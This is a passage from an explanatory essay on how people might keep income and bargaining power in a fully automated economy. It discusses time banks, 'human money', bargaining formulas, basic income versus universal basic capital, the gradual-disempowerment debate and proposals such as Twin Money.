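The families might still choose each other over the machine. Someone who has no other work gives up little by spending an hour helping a neighbor, so even a slight preference for human help could be enough to keep people trading with each other.

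### Whether people prefer human services

Restrepo expects most such preferences to give way if the machine is good enough. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when they could have a system that matches the best in the world, knows them perfectly and never gets tired. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked a human touch. These thought experiments are most persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure.

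People sometimes want a human to do the work, even when a machine could do it better. Thompson and colleagues point out that sports fans care about human struggle and achievement, which a machine can't provide however well it performs. But millions of people can watch the same few athletes, so sport supports few jobs for the size of its audience. A preference for human carers would support many more jobs, because a carer can look after only a few people at a time.

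Korinek and Suh model a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. But they also discuss why such jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving trials to people. If robots became good enough, a congregation might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one.

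*Machine money and people money* (2016), by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, reports that American craft breweries had more than 10% of the beer market in 2016 and charged about twice as much as mass producers. In the first quarter of that year, 25 million customers bought handmade goods on Etsy. These sales suggest that many people will pay extra for something made by a person or a small business. But craft beer may taste better, its brewers use machines too, and most of the market still went to cheaper beer. The customers also had incomes, and people in a neighborhood without wages would not.

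We can't infer much about care, teaching or company from beer or crafts. The time banks offer a little evidence on company, since members in Cambridgeshire spent more hours on social events than on any other activity, though they could have watched television instead. This is a good sign that people will keep wanting each other's company, but they may not pay for it. Friends rarely charge each other, so someone could be popular with her neighbors and still be unable to buy food.

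To find out whether a preference for human care could support many jobs, researchers would have to offer people a choice between human and machine care of similar quality at different prices. They would also have to repeat the test as people got used to the machines, because a patient who wants a human nurse when the machine is new might feel differently after a year.

### Machine money and human money

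Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, suggested to O'Reilly that an automated economy might need two kinds of money. "Machine money" would buy things that machines produce, such as a factory-made table, which keep getting cheaper. "Human money" would buy things that only people can produce, such as a table made by a local carpenter. Their prices would be roughly proportional to the hours they take, so they would stay about the same.

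Buchheit would give everyone machine money as a "citizen's dividend," paid for by taxing some of the gains from machines. Time credits are already a kind of human money.

This arrangement could give the invented household everything it had before its members lost their jobs. Once goods have become ten times cheaper, a dividend of 29 units would pay for its goods and rent, and its members could earn the other 35 units by helping their neighbors. But they would depend on the dividend to replace their wages. If it were only 10 units, the household would be 19 units short for goods and rent however many hours its members worked for their neighbors, unless someone with machine money to spare wanted their help.

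The household could try to exchange human money for machine money. But its neighbors would all need machine money too, so the exchange rate would depend on how many human services the owners wanted. If they wanted few, a day's work might buy very little food. Banning the exchange would not help, because human money would then buy no food.

Land fits neither kind of money, since neither machines nor people produce it. A landlord has no reason to cut the rent when machine-made goods become cheaper. Buchheit expects the dividend to buy more each year as those goods fall in price, and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told O'Reilly that something that cost $35,000 at the time might one day cost $3,500. But if rent tripled, the household would need a dividend of 79 units instead of 29. Thomas Paine's proposal of the 1790s, which O'Reilly cites as the American origin of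 the idea, deals with this better because it would share the value of land itself. A dividend funded that way would tend to rise with rents.

O'Reilly, who calls these ideas half-formed, would divide human money further into "creativity money" and "caring money." Creativity money pays for music, fashion, good restaurants and other things people buy for beauty or status. O'Reilly thinks people will always want more of these things, but a few performers can satisfy a large audience. The musician Jack Conte told O'Reilly that a video with 17 million views had earned $3,500 in advertising. Hank Green, who makes YouTube videos, began paying his bills from them when he reached about a million views a month. In 2016 he counted 37,000 channels above that level, which is a lot of new jobs for one website but far too few for everyone whom machines might replace.

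Caring money pays for childcare, teaching and nursing. O'Reilly considers care a necessity, like food and shelter, that a just society should not deny to anyone. But people who need the most care are often the least able to earn it by caring for others, which is why frail members of Mizushima's labor bank in Osaka ran out of love currency. A government could give caring money to a bedridden widow, but she would still have to find carers willing to accept it. If the carers had no wages either, they would probably prefer money that also bought food.

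## Which claims would give people bargaining power in an automated economy

In an automated economy, most people would need food, goods and land that others owned. The wages they could earn from the owners would depend on how well each side could manage without the other. If the owners had little use for human work, people would need a claim that did not depend on their labor, such as a legal right to a public income or a share in the machines.

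### What a person can get from a bargain

Suppose a gardener named Marta and a landowner can together produce 100 units of output a month. Economists often use a simple formula to predict how two sides will divide their output. Marta receives d + β(S − d − D), where S is the joint output, d is Marta's fallback (what she would get without a deal) and D is the landowner's. β is Marta's share of S − d − D, the gain from working together.

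If Marta could get 10 units elsewhere and the landowner could get 20, they gain 70 by working together. With β at 0.5, Marta receives 10 plus half of 70, or 45, and the landowner receives 55.

The landowner then buys machines that produce 95 units without any help. Marta could raise output only to 105, so the gain from working together is 105 − 10 − 95 = 0. She receives her fallback of 10, and tougher negotiating wouldn't help her because there is no gain to divide.

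Suppose a time bank now opens and raises Marta's fallback to 13. She and the employer would then produce 3 units less together than apart, so she turns down the job and lives on 13. Before automation, the same time bank would have raised her pay from 45 to 46.5. The time bank therefore adds more to her income after automation than before, but she still has less than a third of what she used to earn.

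### Strikes, votes and laws

The formula treats both fallbacks as fixed, but people can change them by organizing. If Marta and thousands of others blockaded the machines and cut the landowner's fallback from 95 to 55, there would be 40 units to divide and she would receive 30. If she tried this alone, the police would probably remove her. Voters could also get her to 30 by taxing the landowner 20 units and paying them to her, and she would then have 30 whether or not anyone hired her.

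*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a rich elite that pays everyone else just enough to make a revolt not worth the risk, so no revolt ever happens. But the threat of revolt comes and goes, so people have no reason to trust a promise that the elite makes in a crisis and could break afterwards. The elite can make its promise credible by granting votes or constitutional rights, which are harder to take back.

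European history offers some support. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research finding that governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when there were signs of a revolutionary threat. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while banning the socialist party that competed for workers' loyalty. The paper acknowledges that a model without uprisings can't explain the ones that occur. It also warns that redistribution lasts only as long as people defend it politically.

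### What the holder of each claim controls

A claim gives people bargaining power only if they control something that someone else needs. The claim's security depends on who can cancel it or make it worthless.

| Claim | What the holder controls that others need | Who can cancel it or make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Time credit | Their own work, if neighbors want it | The organizer, or members who turn down requests |
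| Hours saved for old age | Little, once they are too frail to work | The organizer, or a government that changes the rules |
| Mutual credit | Goods or work that other members want | The operator, or members who stop accepting it |
| Convertible local currency | Nothing beyond the money they paid for it | The issuer, by breaking its promise to redeem |
| Free tokens | Nothing | The operator, or shops that stop accepting them |
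| Public income in local currency | Their vote | The government that pays it |
| Legal right to a public income | Their vote, and perhaps the right to sue | Lawmakers, or a larger majority if a constitution protects it |
| Shares in machines or land | What the machines or land produce | A government, through taxes or seizure |

Time banks and local currencies record claims and can help people trade, but they do not make anyone's work more necessary. A time bank member can refuse to babysit, which matters to a neighbor who needs a babysitter but not to the owner of a machine-run farm. Someone who saved hours for old age has even less leverage, because she has already given the care and can't take it back if nobody comes to help her. A roofer in WIR can bargain with other members, but his power comes from his business, and he would have it without WIR.

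The operators of Sarafu and of Argentina's Global Network canceled some of their members' money. Maricá's government cut the basic income it paid residents, but they could at least vote against the mayor.

### Public income and ownership of capital

A tax on the owners of machines can pay people as much as equal ownership of the machines would. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a universal basic income with universal basic capital, which gives everyone the right to a share of the income from capital. The paper considers a future in which AI can do every essential task and remains under human control. Growth then depends on how fast people can add physical capital, such as computers and robots, and the share of income going to the owners of that capital rises toward 100%.

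The share of income that goes to AI software eventually falls toward zero, because the software can run on whatever hardware is available and only the hardware is scarce. A tax on the use of AI models could raise a lot of money at first but little later. A tax on computers and robots would not have this problem. At 100%, it would distribute income just as equal ownership would, but a few people would still own the machines.

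Those owners would have reasons to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. Suppose the basic income starts at 20% of capital income, which then grows by 10% a year. If lawmakers never raise the payment, it will equal about 8% of capital income after ten years. If citizens instead held 20% of all shares, they would still receive 20% of the income, without lawmakers having to raise it. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that owners would find it easier to undermine a basic income than universal basic capital.

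Ownership would be weaker protection if people could sell their shares. A family short of cash might sell to someone richer, and after enough sales a few people would own most of the capital again. Growiec and colleagues would prevent this by making the shares non-transferable, but then people could not threaten to sell them. If a public fund held the shares and only paid out dividends, each recipient would have about as much control as someone on a basic income. Shares with votes would give citizens more power, provided enough of them voted together to influence a company's managers.

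Both policies work better if countries cooperate, because capital can move. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe would require large firms to give shares to a public fund in proportion to their sales within the country. A company that moved its machines abroad would still owe the shares if it wanted to sell to the country's residents. This gives the country some leverage, but only while its residents still have incomes to spend.

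### Whether governments would still need their citizens

A public income and a right to shares are only as secure as the government that enforces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people largely because they need people. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy, and soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Companies need customers, whose spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and most customers get their money by working.

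If AI did the work, ran the offices and staffed the security forces, governments would risk less by ignoring citizens, even if elections continued. Better surveillance and autonomous weapons could also make protests easier to stop. In the *Crisis without Collapse* model, an elite that no longer feared a revolt would have no reason to make new concessions.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a public income would solve the problem. It would replace lost wages, but people who lived on it would depend on the state, while the state no longer depended on their taxes. In Marta's case, the government would control her fallback. It could threaten to stop her payments if she joined a protest, and she would have no wage to live on while she fought the decision.

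Their main evidence is the behavior of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, makes a similar argument using the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country has natural resources worth trillions of dollars, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But wars have also kept the Congo poor, and other places have shared their resource wealth widely. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and has put much of the revenue into a public fund. In Maricá, residents had a higher opinion of a mayor who paid them out of oil revenue. The Intelligence Curse accepts that culture and institutions can prevail over economic incentives.

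Retired people are another encouraging example. They have no work to withhold, yet democracies pay pensions to millions of them, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire too. But these democracies still need younger people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well in a country that needed hardly anyone's work.

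Some critics think Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how much power humans would keep. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that capital owners would still receive income from their capital and could have AI invest it for them. The politicians and executives who controlled AI would also see any threat to their own power coming, and they are few enough to cooperate against it. If AI systems reliably do what people want, the post argues, a small group is far more likely to end up with power than all humans are to lose it. This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but a translator with no property would lose her influence either way, and the post agrees that governments might neglect people like her.

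*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that such corporations would accumulate wealth at humans' expense. It answers that governments could tax this wealth and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. This remedy is sound if governments still answer to those people, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks it unlikely that people would lose their power without resisting. He objects that predictions of gradual decline include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People also act on what they expect. Bank customers who expect a failure can cause it by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect AI to replace them could organize before it does, when they would have more bargaining power because employers and governments would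 still need their work. Jedlička's argument is a reason to expect conflict more than quiet decline, but it doesn't show who would win.

Researchers also disagree about when to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing the use of AI models, and for passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. The case for acting early is stronger if people stand to lose bargaining power, because understanding the problem better won't help people who can no longer make anyone act on it. But if Growiec and colleagues are right about software's falling share of income, an early tax should also cover computers and robots.

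### Money that people can use to pay taxes

A government can create demand for a currency by accepting it for taxes. *Designing monetary infrastructures for the common good* (Matilde Massó, 2026) describes the view in modern monetary theory that "taxes drive money" because everyone who owes taxes needs whatever the state accepts. Such a currency could give people without wages something that the owners of machines need.

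Imagine again an economy of ninety workers and ten owners, with output counted in baskets of goods. The town gives each worker 4 coupons a year, 360 in total. It requires each owner to hand in 36, also 360 in total, and fines them 2 baskets for each coupon they fail to hand in. The owners have to buy the coupons from the workers, and would pay up to 2 baskets for each to avoid the fine. If the price settles at 1 basket, the workers receive 360 baskets, the same as they would get from an ordinary tax of 360 baskets.

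The price depends on how many coupons the town issues. If it issued 400 that expired at the end of the year, 40 would be useless, and workers trying to avoid being left with them would push the price toward zero. If it issued only 320, the owners would bid the price up toward 2 baskets. The workers have some bargaining power over the owners only because the town requires coupons. A new town council could take that power away by dropping the requirement.

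### Three proposals for new public money

In *How to turn an ocean liner* (2017), the human ecologist Alf Hornborg proposed that every country pay its residents a basic income in a second national currency. The income would cover basic living costs, but people could spend it only on goods and services produced nearby, perhaps within 20 kilometers in fertile countryside and 50 kilometers in a city. Hornborg mainly wants to reduce long-distance trade and the environmental damage it causes, but the income would also make people less dependent on wages.

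Businesses could refuse this currency, but Hornborg expects many to accept it because people would have more of it to spend. He would let businesses exchange part of their takings for ordinary money at a rate the government sets. He originally proposed leaving trade in the currency untaxed and did not mention using it to pay other taxes, but in a later version businesses could pay those taxes with it.

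Say a machine-run farm sells vegetables for 1,000 units of the new currency. If the government exchanges half of them at 80% of face value, the farm gets 400 in ordinary money for fuel and spare parts and has 500 units left to spend nearby. Hornborg hopes it will spend them on local workers and supplies. But a farm that needs no workers may not want much from its neighbors, so it might raise its prices or sell its vegetables elsewhere. Letting the farm pay taxes with the other 500 units would help, though the government would then collect less ordinary money.

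Hornborg thinks savings on health care, transport and environmental protection would eventually pay for much of the scheme. Until then, governments could pay part of people's pensions and benefits in the new currency. Like paying Bolsa Família in local currencies, this would give recipients no new claim.

Massó's proposal, Twin Money, would pay people for voluntary work such as caring for relatives, helping in the community or looking after the environment. The state would certify the work and credit the person with digital money at par with the official currency. Only the person who earned it could spend it, and it would disappear once spent, leaving the shop with a claim that the state would pay in official currency. Shops could not pay taxes in Twin Money, but they would hardly need to, because they could use the official currency they received.

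If Lucía earns 200 units by caring for her father and spends them on groceries, the state pays the shop 200 euros. It would have to raise that money through taxes or borrowing, because a government in the euro area can't create euros at will. Massó says that the money for such schemes comes from the certified work itself and not from taxes, but the work does not produce euros. Twin Money would in effect be a public wage for care. It would give Lucía a much stronger claim on food than time credits do, because the state would have to honor it.

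The state would also decide which work counted, and Massó leaves the criteria for later research. Officials would have to put a value on an hour of care or tree planting. Lucía could refuse to care for her father, which would matter a great deal to him, but the state could stop certifying family care and end her income from it. A person too ill to work would need some other income from the start.

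Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, proposed digital social credits based on time banking. Americans would earn them by volunteering or helping neighbors and could spend them at businesses that chose to accept them. Yang did not propose that the government accept the credits for taxes. Cinemas might accept them, as some British cinemas accept Time Credits, but a supermarket has to pay for its food and would want someone to reimburse it.

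Yang also promised every American adult $1,000 a month in ordinary dollars. The credits might have encouraged people to help each other and given them some recognition for it, but the dollars would have covered far more of their food and rent. Congress could have repealed the payment, but until then recipients could have spent it at any supermarket and used it to pay taxes.
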